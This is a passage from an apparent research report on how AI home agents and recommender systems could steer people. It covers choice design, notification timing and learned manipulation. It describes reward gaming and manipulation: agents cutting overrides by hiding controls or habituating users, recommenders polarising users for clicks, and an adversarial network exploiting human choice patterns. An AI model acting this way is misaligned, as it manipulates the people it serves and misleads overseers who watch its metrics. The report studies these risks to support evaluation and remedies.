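These figures come from slides that Strahilevitz (2022) prepared for California's privacy regulator. The drop from 42% to 37% between the last two columns implies that roughly one person in eight quit at the aggressive screens, compared with about one in 25 at the mild ones. The mild design more than doubled sign-ups and drove away very few people, so a company that wanted to keep its customers would probably choose it. It is also easier to quit an online survey than to walk away from an agent that runs the heating at home.

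Some of this influence depended on words. The most effective designs were obstruction, hidden information and trick questions. Trick questions work through their wording, so the 42% figure doesn't measure the effect of extra steps alone.

An experiment on cookie banners separates the two better. *Dark patterns in online shopping* describes how Nouwens and colleagues varied the notices that ask for consent to data collection. Blocking the page until people answered did not change how many agreed, compared with a banner they could ignore, but showing a "reject all" button did. People could still refuse without that button, but it took more clicks. This fits the lift door example in the previous section, where a delay worked after signs had failed.

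### Interfaces and feeds that language models build

In all the experiments so far, people designed the interface. Language models now write a lot of interface code, and a home agent can build the dashboard its owner uses every day. *Deception at Scale*, the audit of about a thousand online shop components described earlier, is the closest evidence on how AI systems arrange choices for people.

More than half of the components contained at least one deceptive design, and some models and kinds of component were considerably worse than others. Four ways of telling the models to put users first all helped. The best, which appealed to human values, reduced the share of components with deceptive designs by 15.3 percentage points, which would still leave roughly a third if the starting point was about half.

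The audit dates from February 2025, several generations of models ago, so its exact rates shouldn't be applied to current agents. Shops may also be an especially bad case, because so many real ones use these designs and a model could be copying them. A model designing a panel of light switches has fewer such examples to copy. A person who approves an agent can easily repeat this test by asking it for the same dashboard 50 times, with and without a business interest in its instructions, and counting the steps needed to reach each control.

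Ranking a feed for one person is also becoming a standard task for language models. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) is a benchmark in which a model uses a record of someone's behaviour on several platforms to choose which candidate posts that person should see first. The model is scored on how well its top five posts match what the person later liked or disliked. In one task, the model has to serve a deeper motive it has inferred instead of an interest the person has stated.

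The benchmark measures how well a model predicts people, but not whether the model's choices change them. The task with inferred motives still deserves attention, because when an agent ranks items by what it thinks someone secretly wants, that person has very little to check the ranking against.

People have trouble saying what they want from a feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared custom Bluesky feeds built from participants' own written descriptions with feeds built from an interview about their preferences. Participants clearly preferred the interview-based feeds. An agent could therefore fill many of the gaps in a request such as "calm posts from friends" by asking more questions.

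An agent can't safely rely on what people click on instead of asking them what they value. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American X users with the values those users said they held. X's ranking tended to promote posts that conflicted with the users' stated values, perhaps because people reply to posts they dislike (Petrova, 2026, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*). Even an honest agent that learned from Joan's replies could fill her feed with posts she dislikes.

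One remedy is to let people inspect how their feed was made. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a plain-language request into a feed in four visible stages: planning, finding posts, selecting them and ranking them. The researchers have tried it with only 15 Bluesky users. In Joan's case, a visible ranking stage might at least have shown that the noodles had moved up eleven places.

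### From a platform's feed to one person's

Some of these findings should hold for an agent that controls a single feed. People will probably overlook changes in order, since most of Piccardi and colleagues' participants did, even in an experiment about feed order. They will also tend to keep the feed they are given. In a YouGov poll, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but 76% of the people in Gauthier and colleagues' study had been using X's algorithmic feed, which is the default. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because the poll and the study sampled different people and the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds (44% to 38%).

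The size of the effects is much harder to carry over to an agent. Each experiment applied one rule to hundreds or thousands of people, and the average doesn't show who responded strongly. An agent could fit the order to one person and adjust it as it learned, which might make the effect larger. But an agent limited to posts from Joan's friends has far fewer to choose from than a platform with millions, and in some weeks it may have no noodle photos to show her.

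The feed experiments found small effects on political opinions and time online. The experiments on autoplay and sign-up screens measured what people did next, and found differences of 21 minutes a day for autoplay and up to 31 percentage points for sign-up screens. These studies were smaller or less natural, and the sign-up figures include the effect of misleading words. But it makes sense that settling a choice for someone who is tired or in a hurry is easier than changing their mind. If Joan's operator wanted more delivery orders, a dashboard with "Order dinner" on the first screen and her recipes three menus down would probably increase them more than the photograph at the top of her feed.

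## When a choice or prompt reaches a person

An agent with access to Joan's calendar, tasks and notifications can influence when she sees an "Order dinner" button, which has no effect while she is in a meeting. It can choose when a prompt arrives, as it did when it moved her grocery reminder from Tuesday to Thursday. It can choose when to ask her for a decision, for example by asking at 10 p.m. instead of at lunch whether to renew a subscription. It can also fill the time around a decision. Because of the 5:45 meeting, Joan was thinking about dinner only at seven, and she had an hour less to cook it.

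Researchers have studied all of these kinds of timing, but with phone apps, letters and ordinary work shifts, not AI agents.

### HeartSteps and the micro-randomised trial

An ordinary trial assigns each person once, to the treatment or control group. That works for a daily pill, but a phone message might work at lunchtime but not at six. A *micro-randomised trial* randomises each person again every time the researchers could give the treatment, so each person supplies both treated and untreated moments.

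The standard example is HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes the app's first trial, which lasted 42 days. Each participant picked five times of day, around the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. At each of these *decision points*, the app had a 30% chance of suggesting a short walk, a 30% chance of suggesting a brief movement such as stretching, and a 40% chance of sending nothing. A wristband then counted the person's steps for 30 minutes. The researchers thought a shorter window would give people too little time to act, and that in an hour the ordinary variation in walking would hide the effect.

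The app sent nothing if the person seemed to be driving, was already walking or had switched off the suggestions, so the trial can't show what a prompt would do at those moments. The analysis covered 37 people with 210 decision points each, or 7,770 in all.

The effect at a decision point is the difference between two averages, taken over everyone who was available at that point:

effect = (average steps if the app sends a suggestion) − (average steps if it sends nothing)

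The overall effect is the average across all the decision points, with more weight on those when more people were available. It depends on the messages people have already received. Someone who gets four suggestions a day may be more likely to ignore the next one than someone who gets one every other day. An effect measured under one schedule may therefore not hold under another.

A suggestion increased the number of steps people took in the next half hour by 14% on average, or 35 steps on top of 253, according to *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019). The plausible range was just below zero to about 31%. The increase was 66% on the first day, or 167 steps, which is less than two minutes of walking. By the middle of the trial it was 16%. These figures come from a model that assumes the effect declines steadily, in which case it would reach zero after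 about four weeks.

Suggestions to walk did better, increasing step counts by 24% on average and by 107% initially. Suggestions to stretch or stand had no detectable effect on step counts, but these activities add few steps even when people do them. Walking suggestions also seemed to work better when people were at home or at work than elsewhere, though this result was only just statistically significant.

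HeartSteps influences people with words, because its messages ask them to walk, but the trial also shows the effect of sending no message. At the start of the trial, people who got no walking suggestion took 271 fewer steps in the next half hour than they would have taken with one. An agent with an undeclared aim of keeping someone on the sofa could therefore get them to walk somewhat less by withholding prompts, as Joan's agent withheld her grocery reminder.

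The steps gained or lost in half an hour may not change the day's total. Qian and colleagues point out that someone who walks after a suggestion might walk less later. Joan, too, might simply order her groceries two days late.

Some behaviour also needs to be studied over a longer period. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* describes a trial that randomised interns' notifications about mood, activity or sleep by the week, because the researchers expected the notifications to work over several days. The same would probably apply to an agent that tries to shift someone's bedtime.

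### When software picks the moment

Later versions of HeartSteps replaced the fixed odds with a learning algorithm. According to *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the algorithm analyses each person's responses every night, including how they varied with location, weather and time of day. If someone tends to walk after a suggestion on weekend mornings, the app becomes more likely to send one then. If their response fades, the app sends fewer. The choice stays partly random, so the algorithm keeps collecting evidence about what happens both with and without a suggestion.

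*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports a pilot with eight people. They wore a tracker for a week without suggestions, and then the algorithm began deciding when to send them. In the half hour after each decision point, they took 125 more steps on average than in the first week, and the count rose for seven of the eight. That is much more than the 35 steps in the first trial, even though the average includes decision points at which the app sent nothing. The pilot had no control group, so the weather, the novelty of the app or its other features could explain much of the increase.

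The algorithm was also slow to adjust when suggestions stopped working. For the one participant whose step count fell, the algorithm's estimate of the benefit dropped below zero, yet the chance of a suggestion stayed between 20% and 40%. Another participant's response began to fade around 10 July, but the algorithm didn't start to cut back on suggestions until about 16 July.

*A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) reports that HeartSteps has been through four trials, each with a refined algorithm or protocol. In the second and third, a separate part of the app checked every five minutes whether the person was sedentary, meaning they had taken fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes. It was designed to send an average of 1.5 messages a day, spread evenly over the times when the person was sedentary and available.

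*Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) examined 166,742 such moments from 82 people. The software met both targets on average, but not for every individual. The paper tests only whether the software kept to its limits, so it doesn't show whether people moved more. It also reports that the system recorded that a person was unavailable but not why, so a "do not disturb" setting looked the same as a lost connection. Anyone who relies on an agent's logs should avoid this mistake.

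None of this shows that a learned schedule works better than a fixed one. *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications on Usage* reports a small trial that compared the two directly in Healthy Mind, a stress-management app. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to notifications timed by software using the phone's sensors, daily notifications within set hours, or occasional notifications within set hours. People in the first two groups viewed more notifications than those in the third (d = 0.47 and 0.44) and acted on more of them (d = 0.50 and 0.43). The first two groups did not differ meaningfully from each other. The number of notifications seems to have mattered more than their timing, although with about 26 people per group the trial could easily have missed a medium-sized benefit from better timing.

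Larger datasets exist, but they are harder to interpret. *Call to Action* analysed almost 10 million notifications from 922 people and found that notifications left the phone's notification bar faster as the day went on. It recommends sending them between 8 and 11 p.m., but people can clear a notification without doing what it asks. Evening notifications may also differ from morning ones, since WhatsApp alone accounted for 35% of the data. *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?* similarly criticises most research on interruptions as small observational studies with no control condition.

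Delivering messages in batches is harder to test, because it also affects the people waiting for replies. At a Dutch financial company, 73 workers in four teams tried batching their email, while 39 in three other teams served as controls. According to *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?*, the company assigned teams by location because randomising would have risked one group influencing the other. With only seven teams, the effect of batching is hard to separate from other differences between offices. An agent that delayed Joan's email would be similarly hard to test, since her colleagues might start phoning her instead.

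### Preset appointments

An agent can also book an appointment itself and leave the person to cancel it. Health authorities did this with COVID-19 vaccinations. *Interventions for COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* describes a trial by Tentori and colleagues with 2,000 people aged 50 to 59, in an Italian region where many people were reluctant to have the vaccine. Some received a letter explaining how to book, and the others received one with an appointment already booked and instructions for changing it. Over 19 days, 9.9% of the first group and 13.1% of the second were vaccinated, according to *How can we promote vaccination of the mass population?*. Because the count stopped then, part of the gap may be people who would have been vaccinated later anyway.

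A Swedish study used a birth-year cut-off instead of a lottery. Authorities sent letters with pre-booked appointments to people on one side of the cut-off, 1971, and the researchers compared people born close to it on either side. *Effect of COVID-19 vaccination appointment letters on uptake by sociodemographic characteristics* gives the result and compares it with other research:

| What people were offered | Measure | Without the offer | Increase |
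|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-booked appointment, Italy | Vaccinated within 19 days | 9.9% | 3.2 points |
| Pre-booked appointment, Sweden | Vaccinated | 91.95% | 1.97 points |
| Appointment scheduled by default, US | Intention to be vaccinated | 70% | 6 points |
| Money, Sweden | Vaccinated | 71.6% | 4.2 points |

The Swedish appointments produced the smallest increase in percentage points, but only about 8% of people would otherwise have stayed unvaccinated, and the letters led roughly a quarter of them to get vaccinated. In Italy, less than 4% of the equivalent group got vaccinated as a result. The periods and populations differ too much for a precise comparison, but a gain in percentage points means little without the starting rate.

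All these increases are far smaller than the 27 points that preselecting an option added, on average, in the yes-or-no choices described earlier. Unlike a preselected box, a vaccination appointment still requires a trip to the clinic. Joan also had to turn up to her 5:45 meeting, but a colleague was waiting for her, so she would probably have been less willing to skip it than a clinic appointment she had never asked for.

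The letters also had an obvious purpose. Joan's meeting helped her operator because of what it displaced, and counting attendance would not show that.

### Tired judges and tired nurses

If tired people tend to take the easy option, as many people believe, an agent could influence them by saving its questions for the end of the day. The most famous evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

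Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wore the judges down, so they increasingly chose the simpler option of leaving the prisoner where he was. Refusals did take less time, averaging 5.2 minutes compared with 7.4 for approvals. But the researchers didn't measure fatigue, and the effect is suspiciously large. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, converts it to a d of 1.96. When 23 laboratories tested mental depletion on 2,142 people, they found a d of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

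One criticism is that the order of the cases was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that prisoners without lawyers usually went last in each session. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner notes that they did not say whether it was still as large.

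Glöckner's own criticism is about when judges stop for a break. He simulated a judge who never tires, hears cases in random order and has a rough time limit for each session. If the next case looks likely to overrun, the judge saves it for after the break. With five minutes left, only 12% of the cases heading for approval would fit, compared with 46% of those heading for refusal. Overall, 36% of the simulated cases end in approval, but among those that fit into the last five minutes the share is about 13%:

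(0.36 × 0.12) ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

The next session then opens with the postponed cases, many of which end in approval. The simulated approval rate falls and recovers much as the real one did.

The weak point is the assumption that the judge can guess how long a case will take, since Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Glöckner calls this assumption relatively strong and also ran the simulation without it. He still found a smaller decline, of roughly 15%, when he dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study did, and let each ruling slightly resemble the previous one.

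A newer study of the same parole system, *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a smaller effect survives. It covered 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, including those at the ends of sessions. The approval rate fell from 60% to around 30%, although elsewhere the paper puts the advantage of an early hearing at up to 20 percentage points. The decline appeared among prisoners with and without lawyers, and tests of Glöckner's predictions gave little sign that session planning was the main cause. Two of the four researchers also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent check. The researchers accept that hunger, mood or general tiredness, rather than repeated decisions, could be responsible.

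The best test of tiredness comes from a Swedish medical phone line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 231,076 calls, following a plan the researchers fixed before they had access to the data. In the early afternoon, nurses finishing the morning shift and nurses who have just started take calls from the same queue. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, compared with just over half an hour and about four calls for the afternoon nurses.

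The morning nurses neither fell back on their usual rating more often nor played safe by rating cases as more urgent, though they should have done one or the other if fatigue mattered. The researchers also found no sign of an effect when they compared calls before and after breaks. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. These tests used only the calls that allowed a fair comparison, 9,648 in the overlap between shifts and 4,940 around breaks. Andersson and colleagues accept that weaker effects, or effects in other settings, remain possible.

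Their earlier pilot data show how the popular belief in decision fatigue could persist even if it were false. When they used time of day as a measure of fatigue, they found a pattern that looked like decision fatigue. But different kinds of patients call at different hours, so differences between callers could have produced the pattern. The same problem affects findings that doctors prescribe more antibiotics later in a shift. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites those findings and the parole study as support for decision fatigue.

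Other evidence still supports the idea. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. But analysts may issue the most forecasts on days when companies are harder to predict, which could also explain the drop in accuracy.

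### What an evaluator may assume

Someone approving a scheduling agent can reasonably assume that sending or withholding a prompt will sometimes change what a person does soon afterwards, though the effect may fade within weeks. They can also assume that some people will keep a preset appointment they would not have made themselves. The figures for steps and vaccinations don't show how large either effect would be on dinner or bedtime.

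An evaluator should not assume that people are easier to influence when they are tired. Letting an agent ask for important approvals only in the morning would do little harm, but it would be a poor reason to consider the agent safe.

Joan's late meeting is still a concern because it left her less time to cook, whether or not she was tired. An evaluator could check the calendar to see whether the agent leaves less free time before dinner on evenings when Joan usually cooks than on other evenings.

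Studies of AI calendar and email assistants should also measure how the assistants affect people's choices, as well as how much time they save. An agent could save Joan three hours a week and still leave her too little time to cook on weekdays. To detect that, researchers would have to vary the agent's timing at random and record what she chose to do. For example, they could send the grocery reminder on Tuesday in some weeks and Thursday in others, and count the dinners she cooked.

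## What changes when the agent learns from a person's responses

Most of the nudges described so far followed a rule that someone had chosen in advance. The thermostats in the Delaware study kept to the same rule even when a student turned the heating back up. A learning agent changes what it does based on how people respond. Later versions of HeartSteps, for example, were designed to send fewer suggestions to people who had stopped responding.

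An agent that learns from a person's responses can steer that person without anybody having intended it. In *reinforcement learning*, the standard way of training software by trial and error, the software receives a number called the *reward* after it acts, and gradually favours actions that bring a higher reward. If the reward depends on what a person does, the agent can raise it by serving the person better or, sometimes more easily, by changing the conditions in which the person chooses.

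*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tests for this kind of incentive using a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. If a path of arrows runs from the agent's action to some fact about the person, and from there to the reward, the agent can have an incentive to influence that fact. For a heating agent, one path runs from the thermostat setting to the temperature a person is used to, then to how often they override the setting, and then to the reward. The agent won't necessarily exploit this path, since it might never discover that it can, or might find that doing so earns no extra reward.

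### Three ways to reduce overrides

Suppose Joan has a second agent, which runs her heating and was made by an honest company. The agent loses one point each time she overrides the temperature. The company chose this reward because it assumed that a customer who leaves the thermostat alone is comfortable.

Joan likes 21 °C in the evening, but the heating starts out set to 19 °C. She feels cold on 20 evenings out of 30, and on 90% of those evenings she turns the heating up, so the agent loses 18 points a month. The number of overrides is the product of two things:

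overrides = uncomfortable evenings × share of those evenings on which she acts

The agent can reduce Joan's discomfort by changing the temperature or by changing what she finds comfortable. It can reduce how often she adjusts the temperature herself by making the control harder to reach.

| What the agent does | Temperature | Uncomfortable evenings | Share on which she acts | Overrides a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
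| Nothing | 19 °C | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Learns her taste | 21 °C | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Makes overriding tedious | 19 °C | 20 | 9% | 1.8 |
| Gets her used to the cold | 19 °C | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

The last three rows have the same score. In one of them, Joan is cold two evenings out of three and has given up doing anything about it, but the company would see the same fall in overrides as if the agent had learned what she liked.

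With this reward alone, the agent would probably learn Joan's taste, because that is the easiest of the three. Suppose the company also wants to save energy and awards 0.05 points for each degree below 21 °C on each evening. At 19 °C that comes to 3 points a month. Learning Joan's taste still scores −1.8, but making overrides tedious or getting her used to the cold now scores +1.2, although nobody at the company asked for either.

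The agent's incentives also depend on how far ahead it looks. Suppose Joan needs three months of gradual cooling to get used to 19 °C, with five overrides a month and an average temperature of 20 °C. The agent scores −3.5 in each of those months, which is worse than if it learned her taste and gave her what she wants. Its running total becomes the better of the two only in the fifth month, but after a year it is +0.3, compared with −21.6 for learning her taste. An agent that counted only the current month's points would therefore have no reason to change what Joan finds comfortable, though it would still have a reason to make overriding tedious, because that raises its score from the first evening.

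Real systems could steer people in both ways. An agent could make overriding tedious by burying the temperature control in a dashboard it had built, or by restoring its own setting until people gave up, as some of the Delaware students may have done. It is less certain that people would come to like a cooler room. The Delaware rooms mostly stayed at the last default after the resets stopped, but the students may just have left the setting alone.

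The learning can also take place outside the agent. A language model usually doesn't change while people use it, but its operator could write ten versions of its instructions, try each on different customers and keep the one with the fewest overrides. If that version had fewer overrides because it made the override control harder to find, the operator would keep it without knowing the reason.

### A simulated home that loses a point for each override

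*Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior* (Suman, Etemad and Rivest, 2021) tested almost exactly this reward in a simulation. The simulated home controlled temperature and humidity, and lost one point whenever its occupant changed either. The occupants were also learning programs. Each divided its time between resting, watching television and exercising, gained reward for making progress in these activities, and lost reward when the room was uncomfortable.

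The home worked well for an average occupant. The occupant spent 11 steps adjusting the climate, down from 21, and finished its activities as before. A second occupant with slightly different preferences did about as well.

A third occupant was comfortable in a narrower range of conditions and got an extra reward for leaving an uncomfortable activity. With the smart home running, it spent 36 steps on adjustments instead of 26, and it kept abandoning activities before finishing them. The expected reward for continuing an activity had fallen by more than half, while the expected reward for switching had risen. The constant switching made it harder for the home to learn the occupant's preferences.

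This is disruption rather than steering, because each adjustment also lowered the home's own score by a point. The simulation could not have produced the two bad outcomes in Joan's case, because the home could not make overrides harder and the formula for the occupants' comfort was fixed. The third occupant is also a poor guide to how often real households would have trouble, since its body unrealistically produced the most heat at rest and the least during exercise.

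One result from the two-person simulations seems more likely to apply to real homes. When two occupants with similar tastes lived together, the home's settings came to favour the one who made more adjustments. A home that learned from overrides would therefore tend to underweight the preferences of people who leave the thermostat alone for the sake of others, as many of the Delaware students may have done.

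### Recommenders that change what people like

The clearest examples of learned steering come from simulated *recommender systems*, the software that picks posts, videos or products for each user. In these simulations, users' tastes can change, so a system can earn more by changing them.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents each user's taste as a direction on a circle. All the users start near the same point. In two other areas of the circle, users choose less randomly, which makes them easier to please. Users also adapt to what they expect to be offered, gradually moving towards tastes that the system would satisfy.

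The researchers trained one recommender to please users at each step and another to please them over the long run. The long-run recommender pushed users towards one of the easy areas and kept them there. The short-sighted one had the same effect, but much weaker.

To see what this did for users, the researchers valued the same recommendations by the tastes users had at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

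| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By original tastes | By tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, trained on all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender does best in the first column, which is closest to what a company would normally measure. But its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes.

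The last row shows Carroll and colleagues' remedy. They gave the three measures equal weight in the reward, which discouraged the recommender from moving people far from where they began or might have drifted anyway. Value by current tastes fell by about 30%, and the other two measures rose sharply. That was to be expected, because the recommender had trained on the same measures that the researchers used to judge it. Random recommendations may not be a good stand-in for a person's natural development, and the researchers present the idea as only an approximation.

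They also tried to predict how a recommender would change users' tastes before releasing it, which would be more useful to a company than finding out afterwards. They trained a model on 7,500 records of ten choices each to predict how simulated users' tastes would change. A recommender trained entirely on this model, with the penalty, did nearly as well as one trained on the simulated users. Real people are harder to model, and the researchers chose a set-up in which they knew the incentive would appear.

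In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) gave a similar system political content. It recommended 30 posts to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and its reward was the number of clicks. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The researchers also made posts from the opposing side strengthen users' attachment to their own, an effect that some studies have found in real people.

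The system learned a plan with three stages. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the other side, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half it went back to posts from the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click. It did the same with right-wing users and with users it had not been trained on. It could not polarise centrists, so it showed them what they liked.

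A rough calculation shows how this could increase total clicks. Suppose seven right-wing posts raise a left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40% to 75%, the maximum in the simulation. Each of the seven gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing post would have, or 2.1 fewer in all. Each of the last 15 posts then gets 0.35 more, or 5.25 more in all. The net gain is about three clicks.

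That overstates the advantage over a sensible alternative. The researchers also tested a crude rule that picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever had done best. It got about as many clicks as the learned plan. So a company could have avoided the polarisation while losing few clicks, but the system learned to polarise users each time the researchers retrained it. A manager comparing the two systems' click figures would have had no reason to suspect that one was polarising its users.

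Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*, and their definition is helpful because it doesn't depend on what the system was "trying" to do. A system is exploiting its influence if it would have made different recommendations had it been trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on people's tastes. By this definition, Joan's heating agent is tampering if it would have chosen 21 °C for a Joan who could never get used to the cold.

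The researchers simulated all of these people and chose how easily their tastes would change. In the experiments on real feeds, opinions changed very little. The simulations show that ordinary training can produce an agent that steers people if there is a way to do so, but not how often there is one.

### An adversary that practised on a model of 484 people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested learned steering on real people. The software was a small neural network built to steer their choices, not an AI agent of the kind people now use. It used no persuasive messages and influenced people only by controlling what happened after each choice.

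The main task came from *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which announced a competition to find the best way of biasing people's choices. A person chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times, and after each choice sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the software assigns a reward to the left square, the right square, both or neither. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the session, so always picking either side would earn 25 cents.

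The researchers worked in three steps:

1. They trained a network to predict people's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. The data came from 484 people who had already played the game without an adversary. According to the *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, the network had only ten units, which is minute by modern standards.
2. They trained a second network, the adversary, to play against the first. It earned a point whenever the simulated person chose the target side. Training needs far more games than people could play, so the model stood in for them.
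3. They put the adversary in charge of rewards for 157 new people. The first network followed each person's choices and passed the adversary a running summary of their history.

The new participants chose the target side on 70% of trials, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The simulated players chose it on 76.4% of trials, so the adversary was less effective against real people.

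The agent began by rewarding the target side several times in a row. Once the person had settled there, its main tactic was to waste the other side's rewards by assigning them when the person was unlikely to choose that side, so the rewards went unseen. It also rewarded the target side less often, which saved rewards for later while the person kept choosing that side. If the person switched, it briefly gave more rewards on the target side to bring them back.

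Some players tended to try the other side once, get nothing and return. For them, the adversary put a reward on the other side immediately after each failed attempt, when they were about to leave it. By the end, the two sides had offered the same number of rewards, so the totals would have looked fair, but a typical player would have seen far more of them on one side.

This depended on a good model of the player. The researchers also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm, and it got the algorithm to choose the target 73.4% of the time. When they switched the opponents, the adversary trained on human data got the algorithm to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained on the algorithm got simulated humans to choose it 58.1% of the time. A company that tested its home agent only on simulated customers could wrongly conclude that the agent had little influence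 if the simulation didn't share real people's weaknesses.

#### Mistakes and trust

In the second task, people saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90% of them, and hold back for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It trained on a model of 770 people and received no information about the person doing the task. The 139 people who got its order made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 for a random order.

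The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people had become more careless. It didn't bunch them together, presumably because people would then have stayed alert. Two extra mistakes in 350 trials is a small effect, but the task gave the adversary very little to manipulate. The result also shows that an agent can gain some influence from what is true of people in general, before it has learned anything about Joan.

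The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to the adversary. The researchers tripled whatever the person sent, and the adversary decided how much to give back. One adversary aimed to earn as much as possible. Against 209 people, it repaid generously at first, sharply cut repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a player that made random repayments.

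A second adversary, which played against 155 people, aimed to make both players' total earnings equal. It also built trust early, but then used it to keep investments high and share the proceeds, and it ended with a smaller earnings gap than either of the others. The two adversaries used the same method and differed only in their reward, so someone approving an agent needs to know what its operator rewards as well as what the agent can control.

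#### How much of this applies to a home

The participants were online workers who received 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for each smile or unit of money. They had no reason to prefer one square to another, whereas Joan already knows what noodles taste like and what they cost. The adversary also controlled everything the participants could learn about their options, which no home agent does. The researchers had given it a target, which an agent without an undeclared aim would not have.

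Speed is another difference. A person can make a hundred choices between squares in a few minutes, but a hundred dinners take more than three months. An agent that had to learn about Joan from scratch would learn slowly, as the earlier calculation about testing 20 nudges also suggested. But the adversary learned most of what it needed from other people. If the 484 players each made 100 choices, its model was based on about 48,000 choices. A company with 1,000 customers would record that many dinners in seven weeks.

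Later work on the square-choosing task suggests that the result was not due to chance. According to *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, the competition eventually paired each of 3,521 people with one of the competing algorithms. One algorithm rewarded choices of the target side in a regular pattern, with gradually longer gaps between rewards, and suspended the pattern if the person switched sides. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that the most successful approach in the task relied on quantitative models of how people learn. The extra participants strengthen the finding, but they played the same low-stakes game, so their results do not show that the effect would hold in a home.

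### A language model that picks the nudges

Today's home agents run on language models, which have already learned a great deal about human behaviour from text and could choose a nudge without any training on the household. *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a system built to do this for household energy use.

The user sees a dashboard of appliances and can change how long each one runs. The system records clicks, hesitations and facial expressions. A language model estimates whether the user is thinking intuitively or analytically, how ready they are to change their habits and how attentive they are. It uses these estimates to pick one of 23 nudging strategies and write a message. It also uses them to set the dashboard's font size, colours and type of chart, which is influence without words.

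Fifteen people used the system for 20 to 30 minutes each. They rated the nudges 4.73 out of 5 for being helpful and appropriate, and the explanations for them 4.27. The researchers also report that people looked happier after a nudge, but the facial software's average estimate of the probability that a person was happy rose only from 0.017% to 0.05%, which is still close to zero.

The study had no control group and did not measure anyone's energy use, so it gives no estimate of how well the nudges worked. It also can't separate the effect of the messages from that of the colours and charts. The system stores a thumbs up or down and uses it when choosing later nudges, but a single short session could not test much of this learning.

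The paper does offer a working example of the parts, including the safeguards. Its design calls for a separate ethics module that checks every nudge before the user sees it, and one of the software architects who reviewed the plan praised this because a separate module is easy to test. In the version people used, however, the ethics module worked by adding instructions to the prompts of the language model that writes the nudges, so the safeguard depended on that model following them. The limits on the dashboard were also looser than described. The paper gives a font range of 12 to 20 pixels, yet two of the fifteen sessions used 24. A larger font is harmless, but anyone approving a similar agent for heating should check that software outside the model enforces the temperature limits.

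### Removing the incentive

Carroll and colleagues penalize a system for changing people. Farquhar and colleagues instead stop the system from gaining anything by doing so. They call a fact *delicate* if an agent should not use it as a means to its ends. Such facts, like a person's political beliefs, are hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage on purpose.

A *path-specific objective* gives the agent credit only for effects that don't pass through anything delicate. In outline, the calculation is:

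score of an action = expected reward if the agent takes the action but every delicate fact stays as it would have been under a harmless default

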